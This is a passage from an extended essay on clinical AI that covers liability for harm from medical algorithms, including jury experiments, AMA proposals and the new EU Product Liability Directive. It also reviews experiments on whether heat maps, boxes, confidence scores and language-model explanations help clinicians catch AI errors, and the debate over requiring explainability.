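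Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can't get you out of a medical malpractice claim*, a commentary from the insurance side, advises doctors to record why they agreed or disagreed with the software and what they did next. This is sensible for a difficult case, but the busy breast radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed could not have written a reason for every mark they dismissed.

### How lay people judge doctors who use AI

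American juries decide many malpractice cases, so researchers have tested how ordinary people react to a doctor who used AI. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes an experiment in which 2,000 US adults each read one of four scenarios about a doctor whose treatment decision harmed a patient. The AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants judged how reasonable the decision was.

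Participants judged the doctor more favourably if he accepted the AI's advice to give standard care, but he gained no similar benefit from rejecting advice to give non-standard care and giving standard care instead. Participants therefore seem to have given some weight to standard care and some to following the AI, which is not quite the rule that Price and colleagues described.

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) tested a situation closer to an ignored alert. It asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Some participants read that the radiologist had used no AI, some that an AI had also missed the abnormality, and some that an AI had flagged it. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

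| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist looked considerably worse when the AI had found the abnormality she missed. It helped her only slightly, if at all, when the AI had missed it too, since those differences were small enough to be due to chance. In other versions of the story, participants also learned how often the AI was wrong, which tended to help her.

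If the results carry over to sepsis, the junior doctor could expect little protection from the missing alert. He would have been worse off if an alert had appeared and he had still blamed the fast pulse on pain. In that case, his lawyer would want to tell the jury that most of the score's alerts are false, but the hospital can supply the false-alert rate only if it has tested the model on its own patients.

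The experiments are simpler than a trial because participants read a short summary and decided alone, without hearing opposing experts. Every case also ended in harm, which makes any decision look worse in hindsight. English judges decide clinical negligence claims without a jury, and they may give less weight to the machine having been right. The results are more useful for showing what doctors have reason to fear. A radiologist who knows that jurors will punish her for overruling a correct flag may order more scans and biopsies for patients who do not need them.

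### What doctors, developers and hospitals propose

The American Medical Association (AMA, 2026) found in its annual survey that 81% of physicians use AI at work, mostly to summarise research and write notes. Physicians ranked clear liability rules as the most important regulatory action for building trust. The AMA has argued for such rules for years. An earlier policy, reported by MedTech Dive, sought to make developers of autonomous AI liable for its errors, and by 2025 the AMA wanted limits on physicians' liability for AI errors more generally.

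In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) published two documents on AI. The first, a governance framework for agentic AI, assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). The second, on liability, gives distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the AMA argued that nobody should expect physicians to stand between clinical AI and patient harm when so much of the AI's development and deployment is outside their control.

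Liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, as economists of law have long argued. In the sepsis case, it should fall mainly on the hospital, which could have counted the missed patients or assigned a nurse to check rising scores. The developer should be liable for any weakness on surgical wards that it knew about and did not disclose. The junior doctor remains responsible for his examination.

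The AMA's delegates went further on 9 November, voting to seek laws that protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. They also want vendors, manufacturers or distributors to be liable when a defective product harms a patient. Those liable would also include institutions that require their staff to use such systems, according to the Russian news site Vesti.ru's summary of an Axios article by Bettelheim (2026), *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*.

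Protecting doctors who refuse software's advice would remove one of the two risks and keep them from following the advice out of fear. This protection is harder to justify if it covers careless refusals. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, the expert panel thought clinicians often responded badly to sound advice. A patient harmed by an unjustified refusal should not lose a claim just because the advice came from software. Ordinary negligence law already protects a doctor who had good reasons for refusing.

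Other medical bodies have placed more of the burden on doctors. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license American physicians, issued principles on the subject. Jesse Ehrenfeld, an AMA leader, criticised them in Law360 for making the physician solely liable. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard professor of health law, was surprised by the principles' emphasis on physicians and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or implement AI poorly. None of these documents is law. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that some Democrats in the incoming Congress want legislation clarifying when technology companies are liable.

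In June 2026, the Medical Protection Society called for new legislation in Britain to protect clinicians whose decisions AI has influenced. It pointed to the gap in product liability and contrasted British law with the reforms in Europe. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, saw less need for a new regime. According to Phillips, its consultation draft from earlier in the year treated AI built into a physical product, such as a smart fridge, as covered by product liability, but not AI supplied on its own. For the rest, the draft relied on negligence, which lets a court examine everyone in the supply chain. The final statement was planned for July.

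The taskforce is right that negligence law is flexible enough to hold the hospital's committee liable as well as the developer, which strict product liability would not do. But a patient with damaged kidneys needs to know whom to sue before spending money on experts, and Phillips concedes that the law is currently not very predictable. She also notes that the provider of an AI tool may be in another country or insolvent.

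Some developers accept liability willingly. Digital Diagnostics, which makes an autonomous system for detecting diabetic eye disease, welcomed the AMA's recommendation that developers of autonomous AI assume liability for it. The company has a commercial reason to agree, since clinics will more readily buy a system that makes the diagnosis itself if their doctors are not liable for its errors. A developer of advisory software can instead argue that the doctor who made the final decision is liable.

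Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, quotes Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, on a "standoff" between hospitals and the largest AI companies over who will control and be responsible for AI agents. In most US states, he said, the health-care provider remains liable. He saw a possible change in Utah, where Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals, has taken out malpractice insurance. Such insurance gives an injured patient a defendant who can pay damages.

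### Vendor contracts

The hospital and the developer may have agreed on who pays before any patient is harmed. They can do this with an indemnity clause, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. If the hospital has promised to indemnify the developer, the hospital would pay even if the patient won a case against the developer. The AMA's liability framework specifically targets vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

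The man never signed the contract, so the parties' promise to each other does not stop him from suing either of them. The promise does affect how carefully each party acts. A developer that can pass every claim on to its customers has less financial reason to find out whether its model misses surgical patients.

Mello and Guha advise hospitals to bargain for the reverse arrangement, in which the developer covers losses from software errors and carries enough insurance to do so. They think hospitals have leverage because developers compete for customers. That is probably true of a large health system choosing between rival imaging tools, but a small hospital whose sepsis score comes with its records software has much less leverage, because it cannot credibly threaten to replace the whole system over one contract clause.

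Becker's Hospital Review suggests terms that may be easier to obtain: figures on the model's performance in different patient groups, notice of changes, audit logs and a duty to report incidents. In the sepsis case, the performance figures could have helped the committee before the man was admitted, and the logs would have helped him afterwards.

### The new European directive

Legal uncertainty is the most common obstacle to AI in European health systems, according to *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems*, a survey that the World Health Organization's European office published in November 2025. Of the region's 53 countries, 50 responded, and 43 of those named legal uncertainty as a barrier. Only four had liability standards for AI in health care. Patients in the other 46 can still seek a remedy under negligence law, but courts there have no specific guidance on how to apply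 it to AI.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces one from 1985 and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs on a hospital's own computers or over the internet, and exempts only free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) notes that drug and device companies that build AI into medical devices count as manufacturers under the directive.

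The directive also addresses Matthias's worry about learning machines. Its preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. A developer who controlled a later update also cannot escape liability by showing that the defect arose only with that update.

The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link. What changes is how he can do so. Once he has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and can require it in an accessible and understandable form. The court must protect trade secrets, but secrecy alone does not justify withholding the material. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

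- the developer fails to disclose the evidence
- the claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use.

If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that kind of defect, the court also presumes the causal link. The most important provision for opaque systems applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect, a causal link, or both are likely for the court to presume them. Under the preamble, the claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works to establish this difficulty. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

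Suppose the man's hospital were in an EU country and the sepsis model fell under the new rules. He could point out that his score stayed at 31 for more than four hours while he became seriously ill, and ask for the developer's results on surgical patients. If the developer refused, the court would presume a defect. If the results showed that the model detected far fewer cases on surgical wards than elsewhere, he would have a strong argument. If they were as good as the developer had claimed, he would probably lose, because a product that is known to miss some cases is not defective each time it misses one. The law would address the model's opacity by requiring the developer to produce evidence of its performance, and nobody would have to explain why the score was 31.

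He could also be left with the older rules if the model was already in service before 9 December 2026, unless a later update changed it so substantially that it counted as a new product. Each member state had to pass legislation implementing the directive by the same date. If his country was late, he generally could not rely on the directive itself against a private company.

The directive would also not help him much against the hospital. It covers those who make and supply products, and choosing an alert threshold or staffing a ward is part of providing care. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer. The hospital's technical team had tuned the model on its own patients, but tuning that the developer planned and supported would probably not count as such a modification. The European Commission had proposed a companion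 directive to ease the burden of proof in negligence claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. To hold the hospital liable for the threshold of 35, the man would still have to prove negligence under his own country's law.

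## Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

A court can judge a system long afterwards by its results on thousands of patients, but a doctor may have only minutes to decide whether to act on a single recommendation. An explanation succeeds only if it helps her follow correct recommendations and reject wrong ones more often than she would without it.

### Why trust and accuracy can mislead

Many researchers ask clinicians whether an explanation makes them trust a system more. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* (2024), a systematic review, found that explanations were associated with higher perceived trust in four of seven studies of medical imaging. In one online experiment, 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust. These answers don't show whether the pathologists would have noticed an error. A doctor who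 trusts a system more will follow more of its good advice and probably more of its bad advice.

Overall accuracy can also hide the problem. Suppose a system is right in a share p of cases, and a doctor follows a share a of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones. Assume for simplicity that she makes the correct diagnosis whenever she rejects a wrong answer, and an incorrect one whenever she rejects a right answer. Then:

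accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

If a system is right 80% of the time, and a clinician follows 75% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, her accuracy is 72%. If an explanation only makes her more trusting, so that she follows 95% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, her accuracy rises to 82%, but she catches only 30% of the errors instead of 60%. Among patients for whom the system is right only half the time, the same explanation would lower her accuracy from 67.5% to 62.5%. An experiment therefore has to include wrong advice and report separately how clinicians responded to it.

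### How common explanations work

A heat map shows which part of an image influenced a model's output, but not what the model detected there. A bright patch over the lung could accompany a prediction of pneumonia, fluid or a tumour.

A feature-weight explanation lists the patient's details with a positive or negative number for each. In *Designing for Complementarity*, Rubegni, Ayoub and colleagues (2024) give the example of thyroid disease, where the list might show how far age, gender and hormone levels supported a diagnosis. A large weight for age means that the model relied heavily on age, which may or may not be sensible for this patient. For a complex model, the weights are estimates. Sánchez notes that a tiny change in the input can alter a post-hoc explanation, and that two explanation methods can contradict each other about the same prediction.

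Software can also show similar past patients and their diagnoses. Doctors find it natural to reason from cases, but the software determines which patients count as similar, and two patients can match on everything in the record while differing in something nobody wrote down. A related method shows which changes to the inputs would have changed the output. For example, a sepsis score might have stayed below the alert threshold if the patient's pulse had been ten beats per minute slower. This describes how the model behaves, and slowing the pulse with a drug would not treat the infection.

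Language models produce explanations in ordinary prose, which is the easiest kind to read, and a doctor can check many of the claims against the patient's record. These explanations can also contain invented facts, stated as confidently as the true ones. Rubegni and colleagues report that merely including an explanation often increases trust, so people may accept advice without checking it or the reasons given for it.

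### A model that mistook old age for pneumonia

Sarah Jabbour, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and her colleagues tested whether heat maps help clinicians recognise a faulty model. The medical journal *JAMA* published their experiment in 2023.

Researchers recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician read nine short cases about patients with acute respiratory failure that included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each case, they judged separately whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They read two cases without help and got 73% of the judgements in those cases right. Six cases came with a model's predictions, and one with advice from a hypothetical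 colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the predictions with heat maps and 231 to see the predictions alone.

Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave any patient aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. That model's heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs.

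The table shows how far accuracy moved from the 73% baseline, in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models had lowered clinicians' accuracy by eleven points, and the heat maps recovered about two of them, which the researchers regarded as no real protection. Without heat maps, clinicians lost accuracy mainly by diagnosing conditions that patients did not have. Jabbour had expected the maps to reveal the bias, since they highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease. She suggested that clinicians have to understand both an explanation and what it communicates. A clinician who sees the spine highlighted may think the map is badly drawn rather than conclude that the model is using the wrong evidence.

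The experiment took place online, and its participants were younger than the average clinician. Radiologists might have read the maps better. A developer who saw bones highlighted in a hundred images would also have had more reason to be suspicious than a clinician who saw only six cases.

### Boxes around the abnormality

Researchers led from Johns Hopkins University compared two kinds of explanation in 2022, also using chest X-rays. They studied 220 American physicians, most of them still in training. Of these, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician looked at eight X-rays and, after each one, received advice from a fictional AI tool. The researchers intended the advice to be right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a box around the area that supported the tool's diagnosis, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested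 condition for comparison.

When the advice was right, physicians diagnosed 92.8% of cases correctly with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images. The boxes helped most with a broken rib, which is easy to overlook: 64% found it with a box and 46% with a comparison image. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with comparison images. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the experiment included few cases with wrong advice. Physicians also agreed with the tool more quickly when they saw a box, whether the advice was right or wrong. They did not rate the boxes as significantly more useful, so a hospital would have learned little about the effect on its doctors' decisions by asking them which explanation they preferred.

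All the advice in that experiment came with an explanation. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) showed physicians the same kind of advice with or without an explanation in the form of marks on the X-ray. Physicians who were not radiologists did better with the marks. This is good evidence that an explanation can help someone use sound advice, perhaps because the marks show less experienced doctors where to look. However, all the advice in the study was correct, so the physicians had no errors to catch.

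Explanations may improve accuracy only slightly, even when some of the AI's advice is correct. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias, and one of those was a survey in which clinicians said they found heat maps understandable and trustworthy.

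### How easily wrong advice spreads

Wrong suggestions can mislead even experienced clinicians, though less often than inexperienced ones. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the product seem reliable. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

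*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation study in breast imaging, also found that more advanced trainees were less susceptible to automation bias. Only 20 residents took part, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

A system can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem, as may have happened on the surgical ward. Sánchez cites a 2026 study that tracked the eye movements of ten NHS breast-screening readers. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Attaching an explanation to each flag would not help with these cancers, because the AI did not flag them.

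In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. This makes the AI's opacity less likely to be the main cause of the drop in accuracy. Physicians who are unsure tend to take advice, and a colleague's explanation can also be wrong.

### Written reasons from language models

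The experiments with heat maps and boxes tested image classifiers, or simulated ones, and most are several years old. A language-model assistant can instead set out an argument for its diagnosis, which should give a doctor more to check.

Access to such an assistant does not guarantee better decisions. Sánchez summarises a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with GPT-4 had a median reasoning score of 76%, against 74% for those with only conventional resources, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little from GPT-4, but they may have asked poor questions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

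A later trial, planned in *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), measured automation bias among physicians using OpenAI's GPT-4o. It randomly assigned 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of AI training, to receive either unaltered suggestions or suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases. The physicians could choose whether to consult the model. According to Sánchez, those who received the planted errors reasoned less accurately. The training did not prevent this harm. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

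*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of written explanations. The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from a published series of diagnostic puzzles, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's advice, with its mistakes left in, as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasons for a single diagnosis.

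Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. The table shows how often the radiologists' final diagnoses matched the model's. It gives ranges because Spitzer and colleagues reported cases separately by whether the model's explanation was correct.

| Form of advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
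|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five (first choice) | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 91% to 94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons helped radiologists identify and correct errors. Their figures support this when the reasons are compared with the ranked list. But compared with a bare diagnosis, the reasons left radiologists about as likely to follow wrong advice, and somewhat more likely to follow right advice. The model also got 16 of the 20 cases right when it had to reason step by step, instead of 15. The reasons still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for the model's accuracy, but the advantage was no longer significant when they kept only cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong.

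The radiologists could have improved simply by deferring to the model more often, because the model alone was more accurate than every group. As in the formula above, accuracy would then rise even if nobody got better at catching mistakes. There is also little evidence about how radiologists handled the model's mistakes, because only 23 of them saw step-by-step reasons and the model was wrong in just four of their cases. Some radiologists who appeared to follow the model may have made the same error independently.

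The ranked list did badly, which is surprising because doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so readers stop considering others. This can explain only part of the result, because in three of the seven cases where the model's first choice was wrong, the correct diagnosis was further down the list. The order itself may have persuaded readers to accept the first choice.

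### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A model can give a medically sound reason that played no part in producing its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what drove the output. Suppose a patient's notes mention that a consultant suspects pneumonia, and a language model diagnoses pneumonia, citing a cough and a shadow on the X-ray. To test the explanation, someone could delete the consultant's opinion and run the case again. If the diagnosis changed, the opinion had mattered and the explanation had left it out. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge earlier research that found models' explanations were unfaithful to their decisions, and so of little help in verifying the models' reasoning.

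For a single patient this may not matter much. If the model's explanation includes a shadow at the base of the right lung, the doctor can look for it, and a shadow is evidence of pneumonia regardless of how the model produced its answer. The Duke nurses did something similar when they searched a patient's record themselves for reasons to suspect sepsis.

Faithfulness matters more to someone looking for a pattern of errors. The heat maps from the biased Michigan model at least showed that it relied on signs of age. A language model with the same bias could cite a cough and a shadow for every patient over 80, and a reviewer might read a hundred of its explanations without learning that it was relying on age.

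Doctors may not examine the reasons closely. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists in Spitzer's study followed it in 90.8% of cases if the step-by-step reasons were correct and in 94.0% if they were flawed. They may have recognised the right diagnosis on the scan. But every wrong diagnosis in that group also came with reasons containing flaws that an attentive reader could have noticed, and the radiologists still gave the model's wrong answer three times in ten.

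### Confidence scores and warnings

A confidence score estimates how likely an output is to be right, without explaining it. The score is calibrated if outputs with a stated confidence of 80% turn out to be right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level:

P(output is right | stated confidence = c) = c

A hospital can test whether confidence scores are calibrated by counting how many outputs at each confidence level are correct, which it cannot do with a heat map. Even with calibrated scores, about ten of every 100 outputs with 90% confidence will be wrong, and the score does not show which ten. A score that is calibrated across a whole hospital may also be too high for its surgical patients.

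*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (2023) gives some reason for optimism. It compared physicians with a model that detects acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition, on chest X-rays. The model was often more accurate when physicians were unsure, and physicians were more accurate when the model's output was uncertain. Having the model read each X-ray first and pass the uncertain ones to physicians worked better than using either alone. This spares physicians from interpreting a percentage, but it also means they don't check the model's confident readings, and a single comparison is limited evidence for such a large change.

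There is less evidence that clinicians use confidence scores well. The Johns Hopkins researchers displayed a score between 65% and 94% with every piece of advice but chose it at random, so a physician who distrusted low scores would have rejected good advice as readily as bad. The experiment shows that confidence scores can influence doctors, but it could not show whether accurate scores would help them.

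*Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (2024) tried to improve physicians' judgement of when to trust a system's advice. Ten physicians at a Japanese university hospital judged whether to trust the advice, while ten others made no such judgement. The first group diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly and the second 46%, a difference well within chance. The first group judged the advice correctly in 61.5% of cases. Their diagnoses were much more accurate in those cases than in the others, but deciding whether to trust the advice may have been nearly as hard as making the diagnosis.

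*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a Lahore University of Management Sciences trial registered in 2026, tests two simpler aids. Physicians see how accurate the model usually is and a colour showing its confidence in each case, to test whether they accept fewer incorrect recommendations. Because physicians receive both aids together, the trial cannot separate their effects. Hospitals would need to use colours consistently. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, red marked a critical concern about the patient, so a clinician used to that system could badly misread a red light that meant the model was unsure.

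A model's confidence scores are least reliable for patients unlike those it learned from, because it can give a wrong answer a high score. Warning doctors about the cases a model handles badly addresses this directly. For example, Epic advises against relying on its sepsis score in the first hour without a blood count, so the doctor knows what is missing. In the Michigan experiment, a written warning that the model over-diagnosed pneumonia in patients over 80 would probably have been more useful than an image highlighting their bones, though nobody tested this. Such warnings are possible only after someone has found the weakness, usually by testing the system on many patients.

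### From written cases to busy wards

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) points out that most randomised trials of language models have used written cases that do not change. The radiologists in Spitzer's study had no time limit. A clinician working at the pace of the breast radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed may not read an explanation at all. An experiment without time pressure cannot show whether she would accept or dismiss the advice to save time.

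The experiments also contain far more errors than a usable system should make. In Dratsch's study, radiologists received wrong suggestions for 12 of 40 mammograms, and in Qazi's, half the cases contained planted errors. When errors are rare, a doctor may stop looking for them. But after months with one tool, she may learn which mistakes it tends to make, and she can also examine the patient again or ask a colleague. So the experiments are better evidence that clinicians can be misled than of how often they are.

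Some studies come closer to real care, although doctors in a simulation know that no patient will be harmed. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), physicians assessed six simulated intensive-care patients with sepsis. They examined a mannequin, and an experimenter playing the nurse asked them to prescribe fluids and blood-pressure medication. The 2026 copilot study used an assistant that made suggestions during a live simulated consultation, and it also reported a sign of over-reliance.

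In the Kenyan clinics, a large part of the problem was that clinicians ignored sound advice. Most experiments on automation bias would miss this, because they mainly test whether clinicians accept wrong advice. Sánchez suggests studying how often clinicians override a system, but warns that a low rate could mean either blind acceptance or an accurate model. A hospital would learn more by asking experts to judge a sample of both the advice its clinicians had followed and the advice they had rejected, as the Kenyan researchers did. If it introduced explanations on some wards before others, it could then see whether its staff caught more errors with explanations than without.

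## Should explainability be required?

Explanations might be worth requiring even if they rarely help clinicians catch errors. A patient may want reasons before she agrees to an operation, and a family may want to know what went wrong after one. However, a requirement could keep good systems out of hospitals. Suppose two sepsis models raise the same number of false alarms. One catches 70 of every 100 cases, but nobody can explain its scores. The other catches 65, and anyone can follow its calculation. If a rule forced a hospital to choose the second model, five more of every 100 patients with sepsis would go without a warning.

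*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications that argue for or against requiring explainability. It found no consensus and no sign that opinion was moving either way.

### The comparison with drugs

Alex London would choose a more accurate model over a more explainable one. In 2019 he compared opaque models with drugs like lithium, which doctors prescribe for unstable mood because careful testing supports it, although nobody fully understands how it works. Pierce and colleagues give the older example of citrus fruit, which probably saved thousands of sailors from scurvy before anyone knew why it worked.

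London adds, in a passage that Blackman and Veerapen quote, that a persuasive explanation can itself do harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would stop cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

Critics reply that software is not much like a drug. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), points out that doctors can often expect a drug to work outside the trial that tested it, whereas a model may fail at another hospital in the same city. Blackman and Veerapen quote his example of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease. It outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand produced many photographs it could not grade. Pierce and colleagues add that aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they take in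 new data, and that people decide how an algorithm works.

These differences mostly support testing a model at each site and again after each update. The hospital in Thailand needed to try the model with its own cameras in its own rooms, because an explanation of one result would not have improved the lighting.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) answer London better in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. They note that clinical trials are slow and expensive and often enrol unrepresentative patients, so it makes sense to reject bad models before they reach a trial. Explanation methods can help developers do this, and could have helped at Mount Sinai, where a model had learned to recognise an X-ray machine. Cinà and colleagues also doubt that medicine should be content with drugs nobody understands. Developers should build tools that people can understand when they can do so without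 losing too much accuracy.

Accurate predictions are also not enough to support London's argument. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, quoted by Blackman and Veerapen, observe that people respond differently to software than to their own judgement or a colleague's advice, so a more accurate system may not make patients healthier. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, experts thought most of the red-signal advice was sound, but treatment failed about as often with the assistant as without it.

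The same could happen with the two sepsis models. If staff acted on 70% of the unexplained model's correct alerts and 80% of the explained model's, 49 patients would benefit from the first and 52 from the second. The hospital should therefore compare patient outcomes. This is still a form of testing, so London could accept it without accepting a general requirement to explain.

### Explanations that give false assurance

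In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) doubt that existing methods can deliver the trust and transparency people expect when a clinician is deciding about one patient. They consider these methods more useful for studying a model's general behaviour. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

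Babic and colleagues raised a related objection the same year. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they call what people gain from post-hoc explanations "ersatz understanding" because the black box still produces the prediction and people wrongly believe they understand it better.

Cinà and colleagues accept that explanations can mislead people, but they would not abandon explanations for that reason. They note that many researchers misuse p-values, and argue that the remedy is better training rather than an end to significance testing. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because the physicians in Qazi's trial had 20 hours of AI training and wrong advice still misled them.

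They argue more usefully that explanations may work better for some kinds of data than for others. A heat map does not show what the model recognised in an image, whereas a glucose reading has a clear meaning. If the software shows that it treated a laboratory result as harmless and the doctor finds that result worrying, she has a specific reason to distrust the prediction. This seems right, but most of the experiments described earlier used images or written advice from language models. Hospitals have good reason to test explanations based on laboratory results on their own wards, but regulators have much less reason to require them everywhere.

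### Consent and professional duty

Amann and colleagues base part of their case for explainability on informed consent. A patient does not need to know every detail of how an MRI scan works, but her doctor can tell her its core principles and risks. They think doctors cannot do the same for an opaque system.

*The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making* (Gerdes, 2024) discusses a case devised by Bjerring and Busch. An accurate, well-tested but opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor cannot tell her how the system reached that recommendation. Bjerring and Busch conclude that the woman lacks the information she needs to consent.

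Opponents reply that consent has never required patients to know how a treatment works, only what its risks and benefits are. Blackman and Veerapen add that, by some estimates, as many as two in three patients have a symptom that doctors cannot explain biologically, and nobody thinks this prevents them from consenting to treatment. They also argue that a doctor who has other grounds for recommending the operation can explain those, while a doctor who has none is in no position to judge the software's explanation and has to rely on its record of success anyway.

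The dilemma is incomplete because an explanation might point the doctor to something she had missed but could check, such as an old note about a relative's ovarian cancer. She would then have her own reason to recommend removing both breasts. Without one, the software's record seems a weak basis for the operation, although a patient who knew the results for women like her might reasonably accept it. The patient would also need to know what the system was designed to achieve. If it ranked treatments by length of survival alone, a woman who badly wanted to avoid major surgery might choose differently. The developer can disclose the system's goal even if nobody can follow its calculation.

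At a minimum, Amann and colleagues want doctors to be able to tell patients what information the system uses, what it produces and how it learned from examples. This is a modest requirement, because a hospital could put all of that on one page even for a system nobody can interpret.

The argument from professional duty is harder to meet. Its proponents fear that doctors who cannot see a system's reasons will follow it "dogmatically" to avoid being questioned for disagreeing. Blackman and Veerapen answer that doctors already depart from clinical guidelines when a patient's circumstances call for it, even though about half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. They even call such guidelines black boxes.

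The comparison between an opaque score and a clinical guideline is weak, because a doctor can usually read which patients a guideline covers and the reasons for its recommendations. If the guideline does not mention people with severe kidney disease, she knows to be careful when applying it to a patient who has it. A score of 31 alone gives her no such warning. She can still disagree with the score based on her own examination, and her fear of being questioned afterwards depends partly on how her hospital and the courts treat disagreement.

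Pierce and colleagues take a middle position. They argue that a doctor treating today's patient is usually justified in relying on accuracy, while causal explanations matter for future patients because they help medicine improve. They still consider clear definitions of terms such as "acute kidney injury" non-negotiable.

### Who gets the liver

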